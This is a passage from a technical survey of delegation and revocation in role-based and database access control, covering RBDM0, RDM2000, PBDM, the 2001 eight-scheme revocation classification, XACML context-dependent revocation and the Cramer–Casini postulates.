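The basic model, RBDM0, separates a role's original members, whom an administrator assigned, from its delegated members. The can_delegate relation lists pairs of roles. If it contains the pair (professor, teaching assistant), any original member of the professor role can delegate that role to any original member of the teaching assistant role. The recipient gets all the role's privileges for a period that the delegator sets. Recipients cannot delegate the role further, so no chain can form and revocation does not need to cascade.

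Any original member of the role can also end the delegation early, including members who weren't involved in it. RBDM0 doesn't record the delegator. Barka and Sandhu chose this rule for simplicity and call it grant-independent revocation. They compare it with grant-dependent revocation, where only the delegator can revoke.

They argue that grant independence makes revocation faster. If the teaching assistant misuses the role, any professor can remove him immediately, without waiting for the period to end. But professors may come into conflict when one cancels a delegation that another made.

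Grant dependence avoids such conflicts and gives more control over the process, but Barka and Sandhu list many complications. The system has to track who delegated to whom, and it needs rules for recipients with several delegators and for delegators who lose the role. It may also have to cascade revocations, which they call awkward. A recipient can also misbehave for a long time if the delegator does nothing.

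Databases had handled most of the record-keeping since System R, so record-keeping is a fairly weak objection to grant dependence. The delay is a stronger objection, because people often delegate a role when they are about to be away, and they will then have difficulty noticing misuse or responding to it. In a role with only one original member, such as department chair, grant-dependent and grant-independent revocation have the same effect, because no other original member can take the role back after the chair delegates it and leaves.

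### Losing a role because of another role

In a companion paper, also from 2000, Barka and Sandhu, in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, considered chains of delegation. Alice is an original member of role *a*, and Bob is an original member of role *b*. Alice delegates *a* to Bob, who delegates it to Charlie. They describe three events that start a cascade:

- Alice revokes Bob's membership of *a*. Charlie loses *a* too.
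- Alice loses her own membership of *a*. Bob and Charlie both lose it.
- Bob loses his membership of *b*. He then loses *a* as well, and so does Charlie.

The first two would cascade in System R too. The third has no equivalent there, because a database grant depends only on the grantor's authority, not on the recipient's position. This third case is also the opposite of the ARBAC97 rule, which lets Bob keep a role after he stops meeting the condition for it.

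This makes some sense for temporary delegation. Bob may have qualified to stand in for a professor because he was a teaching assistant, and Alice might not hear for weeks that he has left that job. But if Bob lost *b* through a routine move to another team, Charlie loses a role because of a change that had nothing to do with him or with *a*.

Barka and Sandhu found multi-step delegation very complicated and left it out of the models they planned to develop. Their basic model also had no role hierarchy. *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)*, from 2004, added a hierarchy, still for temporary delegation. It also compared several possible meanings of can_delegate to find those most suitable for businesses.

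### The delegation tree

*A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2001) presented RDM2000, a model that allowed both role hierarchies and longer delegation chains. Two years later, the three researchers revised its revocation rules and built a prototype for police departments, where officers on one project often need access to another. In one example, a lead officer delegates the role of participant officer to a reserve officer for 30 days.

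RDM2000 records each delegation as two user-role pairs, one for the delegator and one for the recipient. The recipient's role can be the same as the delegator's or junior to it, so a director can delegate the project leader role, and the recipient can in turn delegate the more limited role of project collaborator. All delegations that start from one original member form a delegation tree.

The delegations form a tree because nobody can receive a role that they already have, explicitly or implicitly. This rules out circles of users who authorize each other and prevents a user from receiving the same role from a second delegator. If the eight grants in the running example were delegations of one role, C's delegation to D at time 60 would fail because D already had the role from B. D, E, F and G would then all depend on B, and a cascading revocation by B would remove the role from all four.

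The system therefore needs no timestamps and no search for alternative paths. But C cannot give D a second source for the role in case B leaves. C has to wait until D has lost the role, and by then D may have had to stop work.

RDM2000 also limits the length of chains. The relation can_delegate(r, c, n) lets members of role r delegate it, or a role junior to it, to users who meet condition c, provided the recipient is at most n steps from an original member. Each delegator also decides whether the recipient can delegate further. Zhang and colleagues wanted both controls because a depth limit doesn't restrict how many people one member can delegate to, and a yes-or-no choice at each step leaves the length of the chain to the users. The depth limit also caps how many steps a revocation can cascade, though it may still affect many users at each step.

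### Who can revoke the middle link

Suppose A and K are original members of a role with a depth limit of three. A delegates the role to B, B to D, and D to E. The limit stops E from delegating it to G. Somebody wants to remove D from the role.

Who can do so depends on the rule, and the literature doesn't use the names of the rules consistently. In 2001, Zhang and colleagues defined grant-dependent revocation as open to everyone earlier in the chain. In their revised account, Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, restrict it to the delegator, as Barka and Sandhu had done. They then define grant-independent revocation in two ways. In some passages, any original member can revoke, while in others anyone earlier in the chain can. (The formula they give for it doesn't connect the revoker to the chain at all, which must be a slip.)

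| Who can revoke | Name of the rule | Who can remove D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the delegator | grant-dependent (Barka and Sandhu; RDM2000 in 2003) | B |
| Anyone earlier in the chain | grant-dependent (RDM2000 in 2001); grant-independent (parts of the 2003 version) | A and B |
| Any original member | grant-independent (RBDM0; RDM2000 in 2001; other parts of the 2003 version) | A and K |

If D is leaking data while B is on leave, the first rule lets D keep the role until B returns. The second lets A revoke it. The third lets K revoke it as well, which helps if A is also away, but on its own it would stop B from ending a delegation that B made. The 2003 version avoids this by making grant-dependent revocation the default, so anyone who can delegate a role can also take it back.

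The wider rules do not stop a removed user from getting the role back. If K removes D, B still has the role and can delegate it to D again. RDM2000 has no denials to prevent this, so K would have to remove B too in order to keep D out. That may be right if B is protecting D, but it is a severe response to a disagreement and would also affect B's other recipients. Barka and Sandhu's worry about conflict between members applies more strongly here than in their own model, because B can keep reversing K's decision without being an original member.

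### What happens to the people below

Suppose D has delegated a role to E, and someone then revokes the role from D. If the revocation cascades, E loses the role too. Without a cascade, E keeps the role even though D no longer holds it. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hole" in the tree and suggest that the revoker could take over D's delegations.

| Revocation of D | Does E keep the role? | E's new delegator |
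| --- | --- | --- |
| Any, with a cascade | no | none |
| By B, without a cascade | yes | B |
| By A, without a cascade | yes | A |
| By K, without a cascade | yes | K |

As with the non-cascading revoke of Bertino and colleagues, the new delegator may never have heard of E.

When someone takes over D's delegation to E, the chain also gets shorter. E was three steps from A, which is the limit. Once B is E's delegator, E is only two steps away, and the limit no longer stops E from delegating the role to G (unless D had forbidden further delegation). If K takes over, E is one step from an original member and could start a chain of two more people. Removing D to tighten control can therefore give E more power. An implementation could prevent this by keeping E's depth at three.

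When K takes over, E also leaves A's tree. In the 2001 paper's example, a director named Lejk delegates the project leader role to Linda, who delegates a junior role to Alice and Dongwa. Bill, an original project leader, then removes Linda without a cascade, and Alice and Dongwa become Bill's recipients. Lejk is no longer in their chain, so under a rule that lets only people earlier in the chain revoke, he can no longer remove them, even though he started the delegation and has the more senior role.

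RDM2000 also adopts strong revocation from ARBAC97. If D received a senior role from somebody else after B's delegation, D would still have the junior role's privileges after losing the junior role. Strong revocation also removes D's delegated memberships of senior roles, if the revoker has authority over each of them. It doesn't remove a senior role that an administrator assigned to D.

The 2003 version has eight kinds of revocation, because it offers two choices each for who may revoke, whether to cascade and whether to include senior roles. Zhang and colleagues stress that users need to understand all eight, since users pick one each time they revoke. Users also have to pick one in advance when they set a time limit on a delegation. If B delegates to D for 30 days and chooses a non-cascading expiry, E keeps the role after D's time runs out. B has to choose before knowing whether D will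 delegate to anyone. Eight options seem too many for a police officer in a hurry, and a choice between removing D alone and removing everyone below D would probably be enough for most purposes.

### When the cascade takes effect

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to carry out a cascade. In the eager version, the system goes through the tree and immediately removes everyone below D, which can take a lot of computation in a distributed system. In the lazy version, it removes only D. When E next activates the role, the system checks every link in E's chain, finds that D is no longer a member, and removes E.

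They say the lazy version creates no opening for timing attacks, because nobody can activate a role without passing the check. That is true for new sessions, but the check happens when a user activates the role, not each time the user exercises a privilege. If E activated the role before D was removed, E can apparently keep using it until the session ends. System R had a similar delay.

The two versions can also produce different results. Suppose B removes D with a cascade, then delegates the role to D again an hour later. Under the eager version, E has already lost the role, and D has to delegate it again. Under the lazy version, if E did not try to use the role during that hour, E keeps it, because D is a member again by the time the system checks. To get the same result both ways, the system has to mark the old delegation as revoked and not just test whether D is a member.

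The 2003 paper does not specify what should happen when an administrator removes A, the original member at the top of the tree. In Barka and Sandhu's model, everyone below A loses the role. A lazy check of the whole chain would have the same effect, since A's membership is its first link. But if A has only changed jobs, the ARBAC97 argument supports letting B, D and E keep the role, because they may still be doing work the organization needs. K could take over A's delegations to keep them in force.

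### Delegating part of a role

RDM2000 lets a user delegate a junior role, but not a selection of privileges that doesn't match any role. *PBDM* (Zhang, Oh and Sandhu, 2003) removed this restriction. (This is a different Zhang from the one who co-wrote RDM2000.) In its example, John, a project leader, wants Jenny to be able to change the project schedule and do the work of a programming engineer, but not to approve programs. He creates a temporary role, puts the schedule privilege and the programming engineer role into it, and assigns Jenny to it.

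John can then revoke by removing Jenny from the temporary role, removing one privilege from the role, or deleting the role. The earlier models lacked the second option. If Jenny handles the schedule badly but programs well, John can take back only the schedule privilege. Anyone else he has assigned to the temporary role also loses that privilege.

Jenny can create her own temporary role from the privileges John gave her and assign someone else to it. In PBDM, a temporary role can contain only privileges that its creator has, from any source. If John revokes the schedule privilege he gave Jenny, her temporary role can no longer contain it unless she also has it from another source.

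This rule is close to the simple one that Griffiths and Wade rejected in 1976, and it has the same fault. The formal definition does not prevent Jenny from assigning John to her temporary role. If an administrator then removes the schedule privilege from the project leader role, John still has it through Jenny's temporary role, and Jenny has it through John's. Both temporary roles meet the requirement, although no administrator still gives either of them the privilege. RDM2000 avoids such circles by not allowing users to delegate a role to anyone who already has it.

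The basic version of PBDM also lets users delegate sensitive privileges without an administrator's knowledge. A second version, PBDM1, splits each role into a part that its members can delegate and a part that they cannot. If an administrator moves the schedule privilege into the part that cannot be delegated, John can still change the schedule, but his temporary role can no longer contain the privilege, so Jenny loses it. The SQL command REVOKE GRANT OPTION FOR with CASCADE has much the same effect on a single grantee, while the change in PBDM1 applies to every project leader at once.

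In a third version, PBDM2, roles delegate to roles, and administrators carry out every step. They might delegate some of the project leader's privileges to all quality engineers while the project leader is away. No individual owns the delegation, so it doesn't depend on whether John keeps his job. However, the original benefit is lost because John once again has to ask an administrator.

### Transferring a role

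In all of these examples, the delegator continues to use the role. Barka and Sandhu's 2000 framework also covers delegators who give it up, which they call non-monotonic delegation. A professor who delegates her role to a secretary in this way cannot use it until the delegation ends. She can still revoke the delegation, which gives her the role back.

Revoking a transferred role also returns it to the person who transferred it, which makes the cascade harder to leave out. Suppose A transfers a role to B, B transfers it to D, and A revokes B's membership. With a cascade, D loses the role and A regains it. Without one, A regains the role while D keeps it, so two people can act in a role that only one was supposed to use at a time. If the transfer was meant to ensure that exactly one person is on duty, the system has to cascade or withhold the role from A until D is finished.

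Under permanent delegation, a professor who leaves an advising committee can hand her place to a colleague for good. Barka and Sandhu found that this made sense only if she gives up the whole role, since otherwise neither of them could do the full job. She cannot take the place back, and only a security officer can return it to her. The colleague becomes equivalent to an original member and no longer depends on her.

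Later work brought these variants into general models. For example, Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues treat delegation and revocation as part of ordinary administration in an extended role-based model, where an authorization can depend on context. One set of rules can then cover temporary, partial and multi-step delegation, as well as who may revoke and how far a revocation extends.

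## The 2001 classification by propagation, dominance and resilience

Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, each with two options:

- Propagation. A local revocation affects only the grantee. A global one also affects the people the grantee authorized, and anyone they authorized in turn.
- Dominance. A weak revocation leaves other people's grants to the grantee alone. A strong one overrides them, but only if the people who made them depend on the revoker for their own authority.
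- Resilience. A delete removes the grant, so anyone else with the grant option can give the right back. A negative keeps the grant on record and adds a denial that makes it inactive. The effect is meant to last until somebody withdraws the denial.

Together these choices give eight revocation schemes. Cramer and Casini note that many design decisions came from existing database systems, often without full justification. They also found faults in the definitions that can pose security risks.

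### What each holder can give

When A lets B read table T, A also decides whether B can pass the right on and, separately, whether B can deny it to others. Cramer and colleagues set out what follows from each combination:

| Besides reading T, the holder may | Rights the holder can give others | Can the holder deny? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass the right on and issue denials | reading, with either power, both or neither | yes |
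| pass the right on | reading, with or without the power to pass it on | no |
| issue denials | none | yes |
| do nothing more | none | no |

(The 2001 paper also lets a holder with only the power to deny give others plain access. Cramer and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own explanations.)

If the power to grant access is separate from the power to deny it, as Bertino and colleagues had suggested, A can let D share T without also letting D deny B access.

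The framework requires the issuer of every grant and denial to be entitled to make it, a condition called the connectivity property. As in the SQL standard, the test is whether a suitable chain of grants leads from the owner to the issuer, regardless of the order in which the grants were made.

A revocation can leave someone with some of these powers but not others. Suppose B gave D the right to read T, with the powers to pass it on and to deny it to others. C gave D the same right without the power to deny, and D passed everything on to E. If B revokes D's right with a global delete, D is left with C's grant and can no longer give anyone the power to deny. The system then replaces D's grant to E with the strongest one D can still make, so E can read T and pass the right on but can't deny it to anyone.

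### The eight schemes and the earlier rules

| Scheme | The grantee | People the grantee authorized | Others' grants to the grantee | Later grants to the grantee | Closest earlier rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak local delete | loses the right unless another grant remains | keep the right | remain | take effect | non-cascading revoke |
| Weak global delete | loses the right unless another grant remains | lose it unless another chain reaches them | remain | take effect | System R's cascade; CASCADE in SQL |
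| Strong local delete | loses the right unless an independent grantor also gave it | keep the right | disappear if the grantor depends on the revoker | take effect | none |
| Strong global delete | loses the right unless an independent grantor also gave it | lose it unless an independent grantor also gave it | disappear if the grantor depends on the revoker | take effect | none |
| Weak local negative | as for weak local delete, until the denial ends | keep the right | remain active | should have no effect | none |
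| Weak global negative | as for weak global delete, until the denial ends | lose it until the denial ends, unless another chain reaches them | remain active | should have no effect | none |
| Strong local negative | as for strong local delete, until the denial ends | keep the right | become inactive if the grantor depends on the revoker | should have no effect | the 1997 denial, roughly |
| Strong global negative | as for strong global delete, until the denial ends | lose it until the denial ends, unless an independent grantor also gave it | become inactive if the grantor depends on the revoker | should have no effect | none |

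System R's cascade is a weak global delete with a stricter test, because it also compares the times of grants. SQL's CASCADE does not compare times, so it matches weak global delete more closely.

The non-cascading revoke of Bertino and colleagues is a weak local delete, but it changes more records than the 2001 version. When B revokes D's right in the running example, their system reissues D's grants to E and F in B's name, even though D still has the right from C. In the 2001 scheme, the revoker takes over D's grants only if D can no longer support them, so D remains the grantor to E and F after B's revocation. If C then revokes D's right too, C takes over both grants.

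Their denial is harder to classify. It is local, because E and F keep the right when B denies D. But it overrides more than a strong revocation does, because it blocks every grant to D, including those from people whose rights don't depend on B. D also remains the grantor of E's and F's rights, whereas in a local negative revocation the revoker issues replacement grants.

Some rules don't fit any of the eight schemes. Db2 for LUW and MySQL keep D's grants in place after D has lost every source of the right, which violates the connectivity property. RESTRICT in SQL is a condition for carrying out a revocation. A successful command leaves no grants without support, so a weak local and a weak global delete would have given the same result. ARBAC97 strong revocation removes a user from senior roles, which is unrelated to dominance.

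### Choosing a scheme

*Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) gives an example of a weak local delete. An assistant professor belongs to several university departments and leaves one of them. The professor who gave him access there revokes it, but the assistant professor may still have access to the same objects through the other departments. The assistants he authorized keep their access, though they may have a new grantor.

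The weak global delete suits a revoker who has lost trust in the grantee and therefore in the people the grantee chose. Aucher, Barker and colleagues add in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* that this revoker still trusts others to judge the grantee for themselves. That is reasonable when the revoker only doubts the grantee. If B has proof that D is leaking data, leaving the decision to C makes less sense, because C may not have seen the proof.

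Aucher and colleagues also propose a more selective revocation based on whom the revoker trusts. When B revokes D's right, B could remove it from only those of D's recipients whom B distrusts, and override only the grantors whom B distrusts. This could cut off E while sparing F. But B would have to decide whether to trust people B may never have heard of, and the system would have to record those decisions.

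The 2013 paper on delegation management adds a fourth choice, between revoking one grantee's right and revoking several at once. It also separates revocations that a grantor requests from automatic ones, which occur when somebody violates a constraint or when the grantor loses the permission.

Cramer and colleagues encoded all eight schemes in a knowledge base system that can work backward from a result the user wants. A user could specify that D should lose access and F should keep it, and the system would list the actions that achieve that result. This would help a revoker who knows what should happen but not what the schemes are called, though the revoker would still need to know that F exists.

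### A weak and a strong revocation by the owner

In the original eight grants, A never gave D the right directly. Suppose A grants it to D at time 90, with the grant option, and later revokes that grant. D also has the right from B and C, and has passed it on to E and F. E has given it to G.

| A's revocation | D | E and F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak delete, local or global | keeps the right, from B and C | keep it, from D | keeps it, from E |
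| Strong local delete | loses the right | keep it, now from A | keeps it, from E |
| Strong global delete | loses the right | lose it | loses it |

The weak revocation removes one record and doesn't change anyone's access. Propagation makes no difference, because D can still support every grant D made.

A strong revocation also deletes B's and C's grants to D, because B and C both got their authority from A. This leaves D with no source. Under the local version, A takes over D's grants to E and F. If D has changed jobs, this does in one command what would otherwise take two non-cascading revokes, one by B and one by C. The global version is suitable when A has caught D giving outsiders access.

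(Cramer and colleagues describe the global version as starting from people who have "lost a permission". D has to count as one of them as soon as A's own grant disappears, although B's and C's grants are still there at that moment. Otherwise the system would never get as far as overriding them.)

A strong delete doesn't stop B or C from granting D the right again. To prevent that, A must issue a strong negative or take the grant option away from both B and C.

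### Why a strong revocation spares independent grantors

A grantor is independent of the revoker if at least one chain of grants leads from the owner, A, to that grantor without passing through the revoker. Nobody is independent of A, because every chain starts with A. C is independent of B because C got the right directly from A.

So if B makes a strong revocation against D, the system deletes B's grant and leaves C's and A's in place, just as it would for a weak revocation.

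B's strong revocation would delete more grants if someone below B had also given D the right. Suppose B lets another user, J, read T with the grant option, and J gives the right to D. Every chain of grants to J runs through B, so B's strong revocation also deletes J's grant to D. J can still read T. If C had also given J the right, J would be independent of B, and J's grant to D would survive. Anyone who depends on B can therefore escape B's control by getting the right from a source independent of B, possibly without B's knowledge.

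If J's second, independent source carries fewer powers than the right from B, then according to Aucher and colleagues the system cuts J's grant to D down to what that source can support. The later step-by-step version by Cramer and colleagues deletes the grant entirely.

Strong revocation reaches only grants made by people whose authority depends on the revoker, so it gives revokers no more control than they already had. B gave J the authority to share T and can take it back, which would also end J's grant to D if J has no other source. Strong revocation lets B cancel J's grant to D without taking away J's authority. B could not remove C's grant through any series of ordinary revocations, and letting B override it would put B above someone whom A chose to treat as B's equal.

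The restriction also prevents two people from overriding each other, because they cannot each depend on the other. If every chain to J runs through B, the shortest one reaches B before J. The part of that chain ending at B doesn't include J, so B doesn't depend on J. The 1997 rule for denials doesn't prevent two people from overriding each other.

### Whether a denial lasts

Hagström and colleagues left open whether a grant or a denial prevails when someone has both. Cramer and colleagues show that the choice between them changes what the four negative schemes do.

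If grants take precedence, B's denial against D cancels only B's own grant. D can still read T through C, and a new grant from another independent user would also give D access. According to Cramer and colleagues, denials then have no resilience, and their only use is to suspend a right temporarily without deleting any records.

If denials take precedence, B's denial blocks every grant to D, including the one from A, who owns the table. The denial has a lasting effect, but a weak negative now does the same as a strong one. Whichever rule a system adopts, it therefore loses part of the classification, either the lasting effect of a negative or the difference between weak and strong negatives.

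Precedence can also go to whoever comes earlier in the chain. A's denial against D would then prevail over grants by B and C, but B's denial would not prevail over a grant by C. Cramer and colleagues note that strong revocation is supposed to have this effect. In a system where grants take precedence, Hagström and colleagues achieve it by letting one strong revocation issue several denials. A system can instead give precedence to the most recent command, but then any new grant cancels an old denial, so no revocation is resilient. SQL Server's GRANT works much like this for denials of the same permission on the same object.

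To undo a weak global negative, the system only has to remove the denial. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, the other three negative schemes also create auxiliary records, which the system has to remove at the same time. Suppose B has granted a privilege to D, who has no other source for it, and A suspends B with a local negative. A then becomes D's grantor until the suspension ends. When A lifts the suspension, B's grant to D becomes active again and A's temporary grant should disappear. The system therefore has to label the temporary grant with the denial it belongs to, or D would keep a second source that A never meant to provide.

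### Who may revoke

The three dimensions describe the effects of a revocation and assume that the revoker made the grant. Grant dependency, which comes from role-based models, determines whether only the grantor may revoke a grant or others may too. Either rule can be combined with any of the eight schemes, giving sixteen combinations.

RDM2000, the role-based model of Zhang and colleagues, has eight kinds of revocation, but propagation is the only dimension they share with the 2001 classification. Resilience does not apply because the model has no denials, and dominance hardly applies because the model has no second delegators for the same role.

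Combining grant independence with a strong revocation requires deciding whether to measure dominance from the revoker or from the original grantor. The definition of dominance refers to grantors who depend on the revoker, but until now the revoker and the original grantor were the same person. Suppose A may revoke B's grant to D directly and chooses a strong revocation. If dependence on A counts, the system also deletes C's grant to D, and D loses the right. If dependence on B counts, C's grant stands and D keeps the right. Measuring from A seems correct because A is exercising the authority. It would also match RDM2000, where the person who revokes without a cascade takes over the delegations below.

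Even under grant dependence, strong revocation lets people cancel grants they never made. In the original eight grants, A has given D nothing, so A has nothing to revoke. But A can grant D the right directly and then revoke it with a strong delete, which also removes B's and C's grants to D. A system that allows strong revocation therefore gains little by requiring this extra step.

### Authority certificates in 2002

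In 2002, Firozabadi and Sergot applied the classification to authority certificates, which people use to create access rights for others or to give others the authority to create them. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* describes the resulting logic program for reasoning about certificates, revocations, and the privileges they create and destroy. Resilience did not apply to this system, and propagation was easy to specify. Dominance could be encoded, but it raised further questions that they left for future work.

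Resilience probably dropped out because a revocation applies to a particular certificate. If B revokes the certificate that gave D the right, B or C can still issue D a new one.

Propagation depends on dates. Rissanen and Seitz (2008), in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, explain that a revocation in the privilege calculus can have different times from which it takes effect, and that the choice of time determines whether it cascades. Suppose the eight grants are certificates, each valid if its issuer had authority when issuing it, and B revokes D's certificate at time 100:

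| Revocation takes effect from | D's authority when D issued the certificates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| time 100 | from B at time 50, from B and C at time 70 | E, F and G keep the right |
| time 40 | none at time 50, from C at time 70 | E and G lose the right, F keeps it |

Backdating the revocation to the original grant gives the same result as System R, which treats a revoked grant as if it had never happened. Revoking from the present does not cascade, and B doesn't have to take over D's grants, so an investigator can still see that D chose E. B could also pick a time in between. If B knows that D began leaking data at time 65, B can keep D's earlier decisions and discard the later ones, except that C's certificate would still support the later ones.

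Dominance is likely to be harder to implement with certificates because a strong revocation must account for everyone else who granted the right to the same holder. A database keeps those grants in one catalog. In a widely distributed system, Aucher and colleagues note, it may be extremely difficult even to ensure in advance that every issuer is entitled to make a grant. The system can instead check for a valid chain when someone tries to use the right.

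### Revocation that depends on the request

A draft extension to the policy language XACML specified how to check whether someone had the right to issue a policy, but not how to revoke one. Rissanen and Seitz designed a revocation rule for XACML. Under their rule, current administrators can revoke any policy they could issue themselves, but former administrators can't revoke even the policies they wrote.

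A single XACML policy can cover several resources under different authorities. In the paper's example, Eve is an administrator in an engineering department. John, a printer administrator, has authorized administrators like her to write policies about printers, and Alice, a web administrator, has done the same for internal web pages. Eve writes one policy that lets engineers use both a printer and a web page. Carol, another printer administrator, then revokes the policy.

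Bob, an engineer, now tries to use the printer. The system handles his request as follows:

1. It starts with Eve's policy and looks for a policy that authorized Eve to write it. For a printer, that is John's.
2. It checks whether John was authorized to issue his own policy, and finds a trusted policy that gives this power to printer administrators.
3. Before accepting that link, it repeats the check with Carol's name in place of John's. Carol is a printer administrator too, so her revocation counts and the system rejects the link.
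4. It looks for another route to a trusted policy, finds none, and refuses Bob's request.

If Bob asks for the web page instead, the chain runs through Alice to a trusted policy about web administrators. Carol isn't a web administrator, so her revocation has no effect and Bob gets access. Rissanen and Seitz call this context dependency, and they knew of no other access control model that had it.

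In the databases, each privilege on each table had its own grant graph, and a revocation in one graph did not affect the others. Eve's policy belongs to two such graphs. Context dependency keeps the graphs separate, so Carol can cancel the part of the policy she has authority over without affecting Alice's part.

Rissanen and Seitz classify their own rule using the 2001 scheme. It is not resilient, because a revocation applies to one particular policy and somebody can issue another like it. It is global, because it invalidates everything that depended on the revoked policy. It is weak, because a second policy that grants the same permission remains in force. In the 2001 paper's terms, it is a weak global delete with grant-independent revocation added. An organization can avoid the cascade by removing an administrator's position instead of revoking a policy. The system checks the position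 an issuer held when they wrote a policy, so the policies of someone who changes jobs remain valid.

Rissanen and Seitz also considered letting administrators revoke policies they could have supported only indirectly, through other people's policies. This makes checking a request NP-complete, because whether the system can use one policy may depend on which others it has already used along the route. The benefit is small, since an administrator can revoke a policy higher up and let the cascade remove the ones below. The two researchers expected real systems to leave this option out.

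They worried that administrators would find the rule hard to follow even without indirect revocation. Eve's policy stays in the database after Carol revokes it, and nobody can tell whether it is in force unless they know which resource a user wants. The database also grows with every revocation unless policies expire.

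## Faults found in the classification, and postulates for revocation, 2015 to 2017

Hagström and colleagues described in words what each of their eight schemes should do and defined what the system does to the grants under each one. In 2017, Cramer and Casini found that the descriptions and definitions don't always match. They warn that many of the faults leave someone with access that should have ended, but this happens in only one of their worked examples. In the others, people lose access they should have kept.

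### Results that depend on who acts first

Suppose A owns table T and has let both B and C read it. B is about to grant C the same right, and A is about to revoke B's right with a strong global delete. If A acts first, B can no longer make the grant, and C keeps the right from A. If B acts first, C loses the right altogether.

This happens because the scheme treats everyone who loses a grant as a new target. After deleting B's grant to C, it also overrides any other grants to C from people who depend on A, as well as the grant A made to C directly. With a weak global delete, C would have lost only B's grant. The choice between strong and weak revocation should not matter here, because the two should differ only in how they treat other people's grants to B, and only A has granted B anything.

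If B expects A to issue a strong global delete, B could exploit this fault by first granting the right to every colleague who already has it from A. A's command would then take the right away from all of them.

The other ordering fault concerns the strong local negative, which suspends one user but keeps the grants that user has made. Removing C from the eight-grant example leaves a single chain from A through B, D and E to G. A is about to suspend D with a strong local negative, and B is about to revoke D's right with a weak global delete.

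If A acts first, A takes over as E's grantor, and B's command no longer affects E. If B acts first, E loses the right along with D, so A's later suspension cannot preserve it. This is the example in which E can keep access that should have ended. Cramer and Casini object that E still benefits from B's grant to D after B has deleted it, although a delete should leave no trace of the grant.

It is less obvious that E should lose the right, since A owns the table and chose a revocation that spares D's recipients. Either result is defensible, but the result should not depend on whether A's or B's command runs first.

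 Either result is defensible, but it should not depend on whether A or B types faster.

### Denials and deletes that last too long

A weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place, while a negative revocation should block new grants from anyone. Cramer and Casini drop the weak negative revocation as contradictory because it would have to do both. Hagström and colleagues had defended it as a way to suspend a right temporarily. Cramer and Casini instead use a delete for this purpose, which removes the revoked grant but keeps the grants further down the chain on record as inactive. If B deletes D's right and restores it a week later, E and G automatically regain access. This is convenient after a mistake, but after a year B may have forgotten that restoring D's right also restores theirs.

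Strong deletes have the opposite problem, because nothing brings the deleted grants back. Suppose A grants B a right and gives C the power to override everybody's grants, including A's. C uses a strong delete against B, which removes A's grant. A then decides that C can't be trusted with this power and withdraws it. B still has no access until somebody notices and issues a new grant. (The 2001 schemes let C override only people whose authority depends on C, so the example assumes a broader power than they provide.)

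A denial can also remain in force after its issuer loses the authority to deny. Hagström and colleagues did not allow one denial to deactivate another, because they didn't want a revocation to give anyone more access. Suppose B has denied D the right to read table T, and A then revokes B's power to issue denials. If A uses a negative, B's denial stays in force and D still cannot read T. If A uses a delete, B's denial disappears and D can read T again, so the restriction does not achieve its purpose.

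### Four postulates

To find such faults systematically, Cramer and Casini borrowed a method from social choice theory, which studies voting and other collective decisions. Theorists in that field state conditions that any good voting system should meet, then prove which systems meet them. Here the conditions, or postulates, apply to revocation rules.

A set of revocation rules is a function F that takes a list Π of all grants and revocations, in the order users issued them, and returns F(Π), the set of users who have access. Adding command a to the end of Π gives Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩. The command revoke(i, j, π, d, p, r) means that user i revokes permission π from user j with dominance d, propagation p (L for local, G for global) and resilience r (N for non-resilient, R for resilient).

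| Postulate | In words | In notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locality | A local revocation changes only its target's access | F(Π ⊕ ⟨revoke(i, j, π, d, L, r)⟩) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j} |
| Resilience Indifference | If a revocation is the latest command, its resilience makes no difference yet | F(Π ⊕ ⟨b⟩) = F(Π ⊕ ⟨b′⟩), where b has r = N, b′ has r = R, and they are otherwise identical |
| Access from Revocation | A revocation a gives nobody new access, unless it takes away the power to make strong revocations | F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) ⊆ F(Π) |
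| Timing Indifference | Swapping two neighboring commands makes no difference, with two exceptions | F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ ⊕ Π₂) |

For Timing Indifference, let i issue a₁ with j as its target, and let k issue a₂ with l as its target. The equation must hold if all of these conditions are true:

1. a₁ is a grant or a global revocation, or k ≠ j.
2. a₁ is a grant or a resilient revocation, or l ≠ j.
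3. a₂ is a grant or a global revocation, or i ≠ l.
4. a₂ is a grant or a resilient revocation, or j ≠ l.

The order of two commands may matter if one is a local revocation and its target issued the other, because a local revocation preserves only the grants its target has already made. The order may also matter if one is a non-resilient revocation and the other has the same target, because a later grant can restore the right.

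As printed, these conditions don't cover the example in which A suspends D and B deletes D's right, because both commands target D and B's is non-resilient. They do cover a variant with the same fault, in which A suspends E instead and B still deletes D's right. The targets now differ, so the order should not matter. Under the 2001 rules, however, G keeps the right if A acts first and loses it if B does.

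Cramer and Casini tested both versions of the 2001 rules, a revised set from *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (2015), and their own:

| Rules | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001, grants take precedence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2001, denials take precedence | yes | no | yes | no |
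| 2015 | yes | yes | yes | only for global revocations |
| 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A set of rules can pass all four tests without being good. A system that ignored every revocation, and gave access to anyone a chain of grants had ever reached, would pass them, because the postulates rule out certain inconsistencies but never require a revocation to remove anything. Cramer and Casini did not intend them to single out one set of rules, and they left further postulates to later research.

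### Three levels of dominance

The repaired rules replace the choice between weak and strong with three levels. Suppose D has the right to read T from B, from C and from J, whose own right came from B. B now revokes D's right:

| Level | Grants to D that B overrides | Can D still read T? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | B's | yes |
| Predecessor-takes-precedence | B's and J's | yes, through C |
| Strong | B's, J's and C's | no |

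The middle level is what Hagström and colleagues called strong. The new strong level overrides everybody, so B needs a separate permission to use it. That permission comes from A, and B may be able to pass it on. A doesn't need the strong level, because A comes before everyone else in every chain.

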